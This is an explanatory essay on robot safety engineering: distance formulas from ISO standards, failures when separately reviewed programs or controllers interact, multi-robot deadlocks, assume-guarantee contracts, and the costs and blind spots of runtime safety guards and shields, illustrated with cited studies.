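In factories, this approach is called speed and separation monitoring. The robot's safety system measures the distance to people and slows or stops the robot so that it comes to rest before anyone can reach it. The current international standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025), has a section on the method and an annex on calculating the distance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) that the formulas come from a 2016 technical specification and are now binding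 in the standard. The new edition also ties the method more closely to reliability requirements for the electronics and software that carry it out.

A second standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers the distance between protective devices and dangerous machines in general. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives its basic formula:

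> S = K × T + D + Z

K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching arm. T is the time from detecting the person until the danger ends. In the dog's case, K × T is 1.28 metres. D is how far a body part can get past the protective device before triggering it, and Z is a supplement. The 2024 edition adds a calculation for mobile machines when the direction people will approach from is unknown.

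The assumed walking speed is also an assumption about the environment, and ISO states its limits. The 2024 standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies to the protection of people aged 14 and over. The robot standard covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A child running at 4 metres per second covers 3.2 metres while the dog stops, 1.92 metres more than the calculation allows for. A developer who copies the factory formula into a household robot cannot rely on the result, because a home does not guarantee the conditions that make it safe.

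Even within those conditions, the assumption slows the robot more than necessary, since most people near it are not walking straight at it. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compared controllers for an industrial arm in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements. The standard method always assumed that the person was approaching at 1.6 metres per second. Given the arm's braking rate and reaction time, this limits its speed to about 1 metre per second when the person is 1.5 metres away and 0.57 at 1 metre, and stops it completely at just under half a metre. With this method, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task.

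A controller that used the person's measured speed and acceleration completed 994 laps. Better prediction explains only part of the difference, because this controller, unlike the standard method, could also move around the person. The arm also strayed far from its planned path. The controller assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes. It updates its prediction 500 times a second and keeps a minimum distance of 25 centimetres to allow for errors. It therefore reacts far faster than the freshness rule, but like that rule it replaces a worst case with a forecast, which can be wrong if someone suddenly lunges.

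Review can also reduce lost output. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people walked around two robots in working factories over several shifts. They replayed the recorded paths against different protective fields and counted how often each field would have stopped the robot. A large field lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep triggering it, while a small one requires a slower robot or harder braking. For one robot, the replays led them to propose shrinking the field from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, which still met the required separation. Output rose by 9% on average at the two sites. The study covered only two robots, but it shows a good use for review, because a reviewer can find out how many people usually walk past even without knowing who will on a given day. The recordings only help to choose among fields that already satisfy the formula, so a mistake in them wastes time but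 doesn't endanger anyone.

### People who appear too close

Speed and separation monitoring works only if the sensor detects the person from far enough away. Someone who steps out from behind a shelf may already be within the stopping distance. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017) covers this case for driverless industrial vehicles. It quotes a proposed rule that the vehicle must start braking but "may not be expected to stop in time". In the test, a technician pushes a cylinder the size of a human leg into the vehicle's path, and a camera records how much the vehicle slows.

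Braking is worthwhile even when it starts too late to prevent a collision. Suppose a person steps out 0.4 metres in front of the dog and stands still. The dog travels 0.3 metres before its brakes take effect, then slows over the last 0.1 metres. It hits the person at 0.77 metres per second instead of 1, with 40% less kinetic energy.

A better remedy is for the dog to slow down where people could be hidden. A reviewer with a floor plan can do more here than a guard that reacts only to what it detects, because the reviewer can write speed limits into the map in advance. For example, if a doorway could hide someone until they are 1 metre from the dog, the formula that accounts for a walking person limits the dog to about 0.35 metres per second as it passes.

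### A wet floor

Some changes make an approval stale without changing any distance. Suppose a cleaner mops the corridor, and the dog can now brake at only 1 metre per second squared instead of 2. Its braking distance doubles to 0.5 metres, and a stop takes 1.3 seconds instead of 0.8. With a person approaching, the dog now needs 2.98 metres, but the guard still orders braking at 1.93, even though the range sensor is working correctly. The freshness rule would also miss the change, because it measures how quickly the robot approaches the safety limit, and the wet floor has moved that limit.

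MiR's *test braking distance*, a manual page for mobile robots, lists low friction, heavy loads and downward slopes as reasons to lengthen the protective field. ISO (2023) likewise warns in its standard for driverless trucks that the condition of the area where a truck operates significantly affects safety. An engineer can therefore set the field for the wettest floor expected, which keeps the robot safe after the floor is cleaned but makes it needlessly slow once the floor is dry.

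Measuring the friction would avoid this, but it is hard to do in time. In *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*, Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026) note that rob
operators rarely know the friction beforehand and that cleaning or spills can change it. They drove a wheeled robot back and forth on five surfaces and compared the speed of its wheels with the speed of its body. The body lagged behind the wheels most on a soapy floor and least on carpet, and a classifier identified the surface with 97.1% accuracy. But the robot had to reverse abruptly to make itself skid, and the researchers measured its body speed with a motion-capture system, which few buildings have. The robot also has to be on the slippery patch already. *Millimeter-Wave Sensing for Avoidance of High-Risk Ground Conditions for Mobile Robots* (2022) tested radar for detecting water on concrete.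 Such radar could in principle warn a robot before it reaches a puddle.

Other changes can make an approved action inappropriate even if the robot can stop in time. While a robot is on its way to fetch a cup, someone may replace the cup with one that contains hot tea. Or a reviewer may approve a delivery to an empty meeting room, and a meeting may begin before the robot arrives. A distance guard would let the robot in as long as it kept far enough from the chairs. Stepwise checking is better suited to such cases because the program can check the room for people when the robot reaches the door, and keep the robot outside if it finds any.

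## Can programs that pass review separately fail together?

Another program on the same robot can also change a program's surroundings. Suppose the robot dog runs the ball-fetching program alongside a second program, which backs the dog away from any wall closer than 0.7 metres. The ball is 0.3 metres from a wall. The fetching program walks the dog forward until the ball is 0.3 metres away, which would put the dog 0.6 metres from the wall. Before the dog gets there, the second program backs it up. The dog shuffles back and forth until someone switches it off, although each program works correctly alone.

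Engineers call such a failure emergent because no single component contains it. It gets past review because each program's proof holds only under certain assumptions about its environment, which includes the other program's commands. Both proofs can be valid even though each program breaks an assumption in the other's proof. The reviewer may never have written down the assumption that nothing else moves the legs, because it was true at the time of the review.

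Language models make such combinations more common because each instruction produces a new program that has to run alongside the existing ones. One such interaction occurred when the mapping program raised the detector's delay from 0.4 to 3 seconds.

### Bugs between components

*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how such failures arise in practice. The researchers chose ten active ROS projects, including widely used software for navigation, robot arms and drones. They searched the projects' 1,402 closed reports labelled as bugs for keywords such as "topic" and "callback", read the results, and confirmed 364 interaction bugs. They then traced the causes of a random third of these, 121 bugs.

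| Where the interaction takes place | Bugs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between software components | 83 | 68.6% | One program reads a map while another part deletes it |
| Between software and hardware | 18 | 14.9% | Several controllers command the same joint |
| Between the robot and its surroundings | 20 | 16.5% | The robot does not recalculate its path when something blocks it |

These were open-source projects, not programs written by language models. The sample also contains only bugs that somebody noticed, described clearly and fixed, and searching for "callback" favors callback bugs. The percentages are therefore a guide to the kinds of interaction bug that exist, but weak evidence of how often generated programs would have them.

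Wrong connections between components caused 23 of the bugs, or 19%. ROS programs exchange messages through named channels called topics. If a laser's driver publishes to `/robot0/laser_scan` and the mapping program listens to `/robot0/scan`, both programs run without an error, but the map stays empty. A reviewer who reads only one of the files can't detect the mismatch, because each name is valid on its own.

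Misuse of the executor, which schedules the callbacks, caused 11 bugs (9%). In one, a timer's callback waited for another callback in the same group to finish. Since ROS never ran the two at the same time, neither could continue.

Poor synchronization caused another 12. In one case, a callback received a new map and freed the old map's memory. A laser scan arrived in the meantime, and its callback crashed the program by trying to read the old map. Tests easily miss such a bug because it appears only when events happen in certain orders. If two callbacks of ten steps each run at the same time, their steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each test run tries only one.

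The joint with several controllers is a simpler case. Each controller had a legitimate use for the joint, but their commands conflicted and control of the robot failed. In the blocked-path case, the robot was supposed to recalculate its route every second, but an error in the logic that chose its next action made it calculate the route only at the start of the task. When an obstacle appeared, the robot hesitated in front of it for a long time before finding a way round. The original route had been correct but was now out of date, as an approval can be when review is slow.

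Chen and colleagues think static tools could find some of these bugs. An existing tool, ROSDiscover, detects topics that have a sender but no receiver, or the reverse. Other tools could check whether messages match their definitions and whether a hardware interface behaves as documented. The researchers expect static tools to help less with bugs that depend on the robot's surroundings, and recommend extensive testing for those. Ordinary review can therefore provide much of the remedy, if the reviewer has the configuration of the whole robot as well as the new program.

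### Two stable controllers that become unstable

Two controllers can also fail together when they take turns and never issue conflicting commands. Branicky (1995), in *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, gives an example with two numbers, *x* and *y*, that measure how far a machine is from its resting state. Each controller determines how fast these numbers change, through one of two matrices:

```
A = |  -0.1    1.0 |        B = | -0.1   10.0 |
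    | -10.0   -0.1 |            | -1.0   -0.1 |
```

Under controller A, *x* changes at the rate −0.1*x* + *y* and *y* at the rate −10*x* − 0.1*y*. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −0.1 ± 3.16i. The imaginary part makes the state circle the resting point about once every two seconds, and the negative real part makes it spiral inwards. A reviewer who examines either controller will correctly conclude that it is stable.

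Now suppose B controls the machine whenever *x* and *y* have the same sign, and A controls it whenever their signs differ. If the machine starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, it moves as follows.

| Time | *x* | *y* | Controller for the next quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 0 | A |
| 0.5 s | 0 | −3.0 | B |
| 1.0 s | −9.1 | 0 | A |
| 1.5 s | 0 | 27 | B |
| 2.0 s | 82 | 0 | A |

The deviation grows 82-fold in two seconds, although each controller alone moves the state along a slowly shrinking ellipse. A's ellipse is about three times as tall as it is wide, and B's has the reverse proportions. This switching rule uses only the quarters of each ellipse that lead away from the resting point.

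If A and B swap places, the rule uses only the quarters that lead inwards, and the machine settles quickly. It also settles if A works on one side of any straight line through the resting point and B works on the other, because each controller then completes half a turn and brings the state about 10% closer. The controllers themselves are unchanged in all these cases, so reviewers who see only the controllers cannot distinguish the stable machine from the unstable one.

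Something similar can happen in a robot arm. Two programs might each hold a joint in place like a spring, one four times as stiff as the other. If the softer program controls the joint whenever it swings away from the middle, and the stiffer one whenever it swings back, then without friction the joint passes the middle twice as fast each time as it did the time before.

### Two safety functions on one drone

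Controllers that act at the same time can command opposite movements, which software engineers call a feature interaction. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) studied this on simulated drones running PX4, an open-source autopilot. On a surveillance drone, one function keeps the drone away from the edge of its permitted area, with a normal margin of 20 metres. Another keeps it at least 10 metres from a drone that is chasing it. If the chaser approaches from the middle of the area, the first function commands the drone to fly inwards and the second commands it to fly outwards.

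Engineers usually settle such conflicts with a fixed priority, which means giving up one requirement completely. Chu and colleagues instead relax both requirements for a short time. A solver searches for a movement that relaxes them as little as possible and keeps both distances at 2 metres or more. In 25 random scenarios, this method satisfied the two requirements better overall than a fixed priority.

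In the worst case, the drone still violated the edge requirement, scoring −22.26 on a scale where negative numbers mean a violation. The lowest score when the chaser had priority was −46.26. In some runs the drone had already reached a position from which it could not avoid the edge, and the solver found no solution. A drone may be able to escape either the edge or the chaser from its current position, but not both. Two guards can therefore each keep the drone where it can escape the hazard they guard against, and still let it reach a position where it cannot escape both.

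In a second set of scenarios, a drone carrying a donor organ had to land when its battery ran low but also arrive on time. The solver could lower the landing threshold from 40% battery to 20%, and it met this weaker requirement in every scenario. No method could guarantee on-time delivery. Chu and colleagues conclude that a fixed priority may be better when one requirement is critical, such as emergency braking in a car. They tested only pairs of functions, and a robot with 20 functions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

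### Two delivery robots in a corridor

Robots can block each other even if they share no hardware or running software. Suppose two delivery robots enter a corridor from opposite ends, and the corridor is too narrow for them to pass. Each runs its own copy of the same program, which tells it to stop if another robot is less than 2 metres ahead and wait until the way is clear. A reviewer can prove that a robot with this rule and good enough brakes won't drive into another one. In the corridor, both robots stop safely, but each waits for the other to leave, so neither delivery arrives.

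This is a deadlock. Tests with people in the corridor would probably not reveal it, because people step aside or turn round. Making the robots back out after ten seconds and try again would not help much, since two identical robots would back out together and meet again. A random wait works better. If each robot picks a whole number of seconds from one to ten, they pick the same number only one time in ten. Otherwise the robot with the shorter wait backs out and the other drives through, unless a third robot has entered the corridor behind the one backing out.

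Runtime guards can cause the same deadlock. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) examines robots that use control barrier functions to keep a minimum distance Dₛ from one another. For three robots that approach symmetrically, it proves that the distance D between them follows:

> D(t)² = Dₛ² + (D(0)² − Dₛ²)e^(−γt)

Here time is measured from the moment the guards begin to restrict the robots, and γ determines how late and how hard they brake. If the robots are 2 metres apart at that moment, the minimum distance is 1 metre and γ is 1 per second, they are 1.07 metres apart after three seconds and 1.01 after five. Although the guards have worked as designed, the robots come to rest at the minimum distance, short of their goals.

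In a long simulation of vehicles avoiding one another, *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) found deadlocks with every barrier-function method it tested. The researchers added a rule that treats two vehicles as deadlocked when they keep similar headings for a second, then turns them away from each other for another second. The turning commands still pass through the guard, so they cannot cause a collision. This works on open ground, but robots in a corridor have no room to turn. *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) explicitly assumes that robots have enough space to avoid each other.

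*LIVEPOINT* (2025) treats safety and progress as separate guarantees and adjusts the robots' speeds before they get stuck. The adjustment has to come early because the paper's theorem that a suitable one always exists requires the robots to have different velocities, and two stopped robots both have a velocity of zero.

### Reviewing the whole combination

A reviewer who models both robots and the corridor together can easily find the deadlock. A model checker will return it as a counterexample if the reviewer checks that each robot eventually reaches the other end. Checking only that the robots never collide will miss it, because that property is true in the corridor.

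Checking programs together is difficult because there are so many joint states, or combinations of the components' individual states. If each robot has 60 possible combinations of position and speed, two robots have 3,600 joint states and five have about 778 million. Model checkers can skip many of these, for example by treating identical robots as interchangeable, but each additional robot still multiplies the total.

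Some proofs avoid listing the states. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, use a matrix to describe how much robots yield to one another, with 25 entries for five robots. They derive conditions on the matrix and the robots' normal controller that rule out deadlock. The method also enlarges the safety margin to allow for limited braking. It avoids fixed priorities, under which a robot could wait forever for a broken-down one that has right of way, and it handled robot failures in simulations. A reviewer can check the conditions in advance, but only if every robot in the corridor uses this controller.

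Review of a combination of switched controllers can succeed if the reviewer knows when the machine will switch between them. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes a pair of controllers that can become unstable if the machine may switch at any time. When the researchers allowed switching only in two small regions, their software found a proof of stability.

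If the switching depends on a program that hasn't been written yet, the reviewer has to allow for every possible switching pattern. Testing every repeating pattern would be enough for linear controllers with two variables, such as Branicky's, but *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) proves that it is not enough in general.

### Contracts between components

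A contract states what a component assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A reviewer checks each component against its own contract, then checks that the other components' guarantees cover its assumptions. The work grows with the number of connections between components rather than the number of their combined states. For the robot dog, the fetching program's contract would state the assumption that no other program commands the legs, while the wall-avoiding program's contract would state that it commands them near walls. Comparing the contracts would reveal this conflict before the dog moves, and would also reveal a joint with two controllers.

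Contracts are easiest to combine in a chain, where each one's guarantee is the next one's assumption. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of three layers for agents controlled by language models. In its example, a service robot has to visit three patients' rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instruction and the house rules, the second checks whether current conditions permit it, and the third supervises the movements. If each guarantee holds with a probability of 99%, all three hold together with a probability of at least 97%, even if their failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues call the extension to several agents the most important unfinished part of this work.

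Programs for several robots are harder to review because their assumptions can be circular. In the corridor, the safety argument for each robot assumes that the other obeys the yielding rule. This is sound for collisions, by induction, because if neither robot has broken the rule so far, neither breaks it in the next step. The same reasoning fails for progress, because if each robot is required to drive on as soon as the other has left, both can meet that requirement by standing still forever.

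A contract also has to prevent choices that are acceptable separately but not together. Two robots at opposite ends of an empty corridor can each enter or wait, and the only unsafe combination is both entering. If both are free to choose, both may enter. A safe contract has to restrict at least one of them, for example by making one wait and letting the other enter or wait. To guarantee progress as well, it has to require the other robot to enter.

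*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gives each agent its own shield, which takes little computation and needs no communication. But each shield enforces only its own agent's safety rule, and both robots stuck in the corridor satisfy theirs. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first calculates which actions are safe for all the agents together, then gives each agent its own list, chosen so that every combination of listed actions is safe. During the run, no agent needs access to the others' lists. The calculation still covers the joint states, so the work of combining the agents happens before the run instead of during it.

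Engineers could also write contracts for controllers that take turns. In Branicky's example, controller A steadily reduces the quantity 10*x*² + *y*², and B reduces *x*² + 10*y*², but each can increase the quantity that the other reduces. If every controller had to reduce the same quantity, any order of switching would be stable. A weaker contract would set a minimum time between switches. For this pair, 11.6 seconds is enough because each controller then has time to undo the worst increase it can cause, but that is far too long for a robot that is losing its balance.

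### A guard over the joint state

A guard that receives the states of all the components can react to the combination that occurs. For switched controllers, Branicky proves that the machine stays stable if each controller's own quantity does not rise while that controller is in charge, and is never higher when the controller takes over than at its previous takeover. A guard may therefore need to store only one number per controller, its quantity at the last takeover, to block any switch that would break this condition. In the unstable example, A's quantity is 10 at the start and about 820 when A is due to take over again after B, so the guard would block that switch and leave B in charge.

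Guards that look up their answers in a table are hard to extend to several robots, because the table must cover every combination of the robots' states. The SafeTap shield's table covers about a million situations for one robot, so a table for two such robots would have to cover about a trillion. A guard can avoid the table by calculating only what follows from the current state, as the Black-Box Simplex guard did for twelve simulated robots. The conflict solver that Chu and colleagues used also works this way. It took 0.28 seconds on average, which was fast enough for drones that received a new command every half second, but Chu and colleagues warn that it may be too slow for larger systems.

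The guard also needs current positions from every robot. Robots from different manufacturers might not exchange data, and people don't transmit their positions. If a radio message is lost, the guard has only an old position for that robot and has to allow for it being anywhere it could have reached since then.

A guard that only prevents collisions would allow the deadlock in the corridor. To end it, the guard would have to choose a robot, find it a place to wait, and send it there, which is a planner's job. Single-track railways have long prevented such deadlocks by letting a train enter a section only if its driver holds the one token for that section. Software can apply the same rule to robots by giving the corridor to one robot at a time. But a robot that breaks down inside still holds the token, and the software must not give the corridor to another robot just because the first has taken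 too long.

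## What runtime guards miss, and what they cost

The guard's guarantee that the two delivery robots won't collide in the corridor holds only if its model of the robot is accurate, its estimate of the current state is right, the fallback controller can take over, and the safety rule covers the harm in question. Any of these conditions can fail while the guard's code runs as intended. Even if they all hold, the guard may intervene so often that the robot never completes a task.

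### A robot heavier than its model

A heavy load makes the robot dog's guard brake too late, just as a wet floor does. Suppose the dog weighs 15 kilograms and carries a 5-kilogram parcel on its back. The same braking force now slows it at 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 2, so the guard should start braking 0.73 metres from a table, but it still starts at 0.65. In the worst case that the guard's calculation allows for, the dog hits the table at half a metre per second.

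Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) say in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* that the hazards their guard doesn't cover include a payload that changes the stopping distance. More generally, a filter blocks only the violations that its model can predict, as Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*. An engineer can set the dog's guard for the heaviest permitted load, which here makes the dog keep only 8 centimetres more distance, but then somebody has to make sure that nobody exceeds that load.

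### A wrong estimate of the state

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) isolates the effect of a wrong estimate by testing three driving controllers in 54 simulated scenarios. With exact data from the simulator, the controllers stayed safe in all 54. When a learned perception module supplied the data, 45 of the same scenarios ended unsafely, for example in a collision with the car ahead. A method that corrects the perception during the run prevented the unsafe outcome in 33 of those 45. In the other 12, the module's errors did not fit the error model built from data, so the method's guarantee no longer applied.

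Guards differ in how well they tolerate such errors. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) added noise to the distances given to several guards for a simulated humanoid. Collisions rose sharply for one guard even at low noise, while a guard based on control barrier functions stayed relatively stable. These results are preliminary, but engineers could run the same test before choosing a guard.

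An estimate can also go out of date. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for a remotely operated humanoid that flips electrical switches. The filter keeps the robot's tool at least 5 centimetres from the neighbouring switch in every control cycle. But the robot builds its model of the scene only once, before the arm moves. If someone then opens a cabinet door, the filter still uses the door's old position.

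### When stopping is dangerous

A drone in flight has to hover or land, and hovering drains its battery. If it can hover for three minutes and needs two to reach the nearest landing place, its guard has to send it there within the first minute. After that, the drone's state is no longer recoverable, even though it won't break any rule for a while.

Stopping can also be a problem for a robot that is holding something heavy. An arm can stop while fully extended and holding a full pan, but its motors then have to support the weight until someone takes the pan. If the fallback cuts the power, brakes may lock the joints while a suction gripper drops its load.

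Braking can cause harm even when the load is ordinary. Suppose the robot dog is carrying a cup of hot tea and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The surface of the tea tilts by about 11.5 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the tea rises about 8 millimetres at the front edge, and further if it sloshes. The dog may avoid hitting the table but still spill tea on the person sitting there and scald them.

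*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot that gives up a delivery while holding a full container still has to steady it or put it down. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats setting down a mug as a fallback that requires a suitable surface and a feasible way to reach it. A guard that relies on this fallback therefore has to count fewer states as recoverable.

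Waiting can be harmful too. In *PA-SaR*, Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) simulated rescue robots in rooms where fires spread. The most cautious of three planners never hit a wall or a person, but it ended up in burning cells more often than the least cautious one. The researchers suggest, but have not confirmed, that when the robot's cell catches fire, the planner may reject every way out because a slip could carry the robot back into the flames, so the robot stays where it is.

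### Harms that the rule leaves out

Suppose a household robot pours bleach into a drinking cup. The arm moves slowly, touches only the bottle, and keeps its distance from people, so a collision guard does not intervene. The harm comes when somebody drinks from the cup, perhaps hours later, when stopping the arm can no longer prevent it.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls this semantic safety, meaning common-sense limits that depend on context and whose violation often causes harm only later. The formal methods that work for collisions often fall short here, since a robot can't tell from geometry alone that a cup is for drinking. Changing the robot's path can still prevent some of these harms. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying coffee over a laptop, where another path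 avoids the hazard. It also describes a robot told to heat a metal cup in a microwave. No path makes that safe, so the robot has to refuse the task, which a guard that only adjusts movements can't do.

A rule can also cover the right objects but miss the connection between them. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never comes near the pitcher, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table.

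Engineers can have a model write rules for such cases from camera images. Tsai and colleagues report that a filter of this kind treated a real robot arm differently when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge. In 30 trials of another system on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary. This suggests that enforcing a boundary is easier than choosing the right one. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which guardrails can have either broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement with limited scope. A rule about bleach that a model infers from a camera image belongs to the first kind, even if the code that enforces it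 is flawless.

### A perfect score from a robot that barely moved

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, built a system that keeps retraining a robot's skills and manages their versions. A shield was supposed to check every action, whichever version was active. It limited speed, kept the arm inside its workspace and out of a forbidden zone, and had a fourth check labelled a force limit. When the arm came too close to the forbidden zone, the shield replaced the whole action with zeros, so on the single-arm tasks even the gripper did nothing.

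The researchers tested the shield on six simulated tasks, doing 50 runs each with and without it. They inserted bursts of unsafe commands and counted how often the robot broke a limit.

| Task | Violations without the shield | Violations with it | Actions replaced with zeros | Success without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Place it | 9,165 | 70 | 97.9% | 0% / 0% |
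| Stack two objects | 10,072 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Sort three objects into bins | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Insert a peg with two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 75.1% | 2% / 0% |

The shield allowed almost no violations on the five single-arm tasks because the robot was hardly moving, as the next column shows. The forbidden zone, a square 10 centimetres wide, was in the middle of the area where the arm works. The shield's safety margin of 8 centimetres on each side widened it to 26 centimetres.

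The original version of the shield had a second fault. It was supposed to receive the position of the arm's hand, but no other part of the program supplied it, so the shield used the default position, the origin of the coordinate system. The origin lay inside the forbidden zone, so the shield blocked every action, even though the arm was never at that point. The researchers corrected this fault before the test in the table, where the misplaced zone alone was enough to keep the robot from working.

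The success figures are weak evidence against the shield. Four of the tasks used randomly initialised controllers, which would have failed anyway, and the trained controller for stacking also failed without the shield. Only the two-arm task had any success without it, and that 2% success rate was a single run out of 50. The share of discarded actions is better evidence that no controller, however good, could have worked under this shield.

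Qin and colleagues blame their evaluation method. Their first test recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task, so a shield that stopped the robot would get a perfect score.

### A shield that works, and its price

The search-and-rescue experiment measures how much a working shield hinders a robot. A simulated robot had 500 steps to find six stationary people on a 20-by-20 grid of rooms and wide corridors with two fires. Dimša and colleagues ran each controller on the same 250 maps, none of which they had used for training.

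The main controller was a neural network trained by trial and error. The shield checked each move the network proposed against what the robot had perceived so far. It rejected moves into walls, people, fire or dangerous ground, and moves to places where a slip could carry the robot into a person, fire or dangerous ground. A cautious planner then replaced each rejected move. A third version added a completion fallback, which permanently handed control to the cautious planner once the robot had gone 40 steps without seeing anything new.

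| Controller | Found all six people | Collisions per run | Harm events per run | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 43% | 117.7 | 175.8 | 12 ms |
| With the shield | 30% | 0 | 12.0 | 40 ms |
| With the shield and completion fallback | 40% | 0 | 12.1 | 53 ms |
| Cautious planner alone | 36% | 0 | 11.9 | 129 ms |
| Ordinary planner, no margin for slips | 94% | 0.2 | 6.5 | 274 ms |

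Each collision counts as one harm event, and each step on dangerous ground can add another, with a probability that depends on the danger. Entering a fire doesn't count, so the figures understate the harm.

The shield removed about 93% of the harm but lowered success by 13 percentage points. The completion fallback restored 10 of those points with almost no additional harm. Success with the shield and fallback was 40%, against 43% for the unshielded controller, a difference small enough to be chance. Judged by harm and success alone, the shield with the fallback is clearly better than the unshielded controller.

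But the cautious planner, which is the robot's backup, supplied about 65% of the commands in that version, up from 37% with the shield alone. The planner by itself succeeded in 36% of runs, which is also statistically indistinguishable from 40%. The learned controller still contributed something, because the combination found more of the people than the planner did by itself (72% against 63%) and took less than half as long per decision.

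The learned controller caused about 409 harm events per completed search on its own, 40 with the shield, and 30 with the completion fallback, while the ordinary planner caused 7. Using a better main controller therefore reduced harm per completed search more than shielding a poor one, if the robot can wait a quarter of a second for each decision. The wide corridors may have favoured the planner. On 500 larger maps, the planner collided at least once in 48% of runs.

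### Three numbers that belong together

Task success distinguishes a robot that works well from one that never moves, but it doesn't show which controller was in control. In the rescue simulation, only the intervention rate shows that the backup was in control most of the time. Engineers should test such a backup as thoroughly as a main controller. A low intervention rate can mean either that the program is good or that someone forgot to connect the guard. Engineers can find out which by planting a few unsafe commands and checking whether the guard intervenes.

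Collision rates alone can rank robots in the wrong order. Zhong and colleagues tested several ways of choosing a robot arm's actions, each in 600 simulated runs. An arm that chose at random among the proposed actions, with a guard, had collisions in 7% of runs and succeeded in 31%. An arm that used a learned model to choose, with no guard, had collisions in 9% and succeeded in 59%.

In the same tests, adding a guard to the basic controller cut collisions from 18% to 4% of runs. The success rate barely changed, from 54% to 55%, but the arm got stuck more often, in 17% of runs instead of 12%.

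### Stop, retreat, replan, ask

A guard with a single fallback treats every problem as an emergency. Zhong and colleagues propose a graded fallback, which goes on to the next response only if the previous one has not solved the problem:

1. Stop, with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Retreat along the recent path to the last state in which the guard permitted some action.
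3. Replan, with more candidate actions and a shorter look ahead.
4. Ask a person to take over by remote control.

Suppose the ball has rolled behind a bench, and the guard blocks every step the robot dog's program proposes. The dog stops, backs up half a metre, and looks for a way round the other end. If it finds none, it asks someone to move the bench. If braking were its only fallback, it would stay stuck in front of the bench.

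The guard has to check each response, including a retreat, because somebody may have walked up behind the dog. The order of responses also depends on what the robot is carrying. If it has a cup of tea, it should slow down gently and look for a table before doing anything else. *Physical AI* recommends that the robot check whether the area is clear, whether the load is stable and what remains of the task before it proposes another action.

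Asking a person helps only if the robot can wait safely for the answer, and a robot that asks constantly is of little use. Samani and Atkeson describe a planner called KnowNo, in which a language model scores the possible next actions. The robot asks its user unless exactly one action scores above a threshold. Developers set this threshold using example instructions whose correct actions they know, which lets them limit the risk of a wrong choice while the robot still handles clear instructions alone.

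### Guards that cost less

People who favour guards can fairly reply that most of these drawbacks come from particular designs. One remedy is a less cautious rule. Dimša and colleagues compared planners with different safety margins on the 500 larger maps. A planner that always left room for the robot to slip found everyone without a collision in 34.4% of runs. One that left room only where it estimated that the robot could slip did so in 81.2%. The ordinary planner, which had no such margin, found everyone in 97.2% of runs, but did so without a collision in only 50.2%.

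However, the adaptive rule depends more on the robot's estimates. At the highest level of sensor noise, the robot hit walls or people in 9 of 250 runs, probably because it underestimated the danger and dropped the margin where it was needed. There were no such collisions at lower levels. Even with the most noise, the adaptive rule did far better than the fixed margin did with none (75.2% against 39.2%, not counting fires), so being less cautious was worth the risk in this simulation.

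Better models are another remedy. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a guard that adapts when its learned model makes wrong predictions. The paper counts unfinished runs separately from successes and safety violations, so a guard can't score well just by stopping the robot. But the guard can adapt only after a prediction error, which may be too late if the first error is large.

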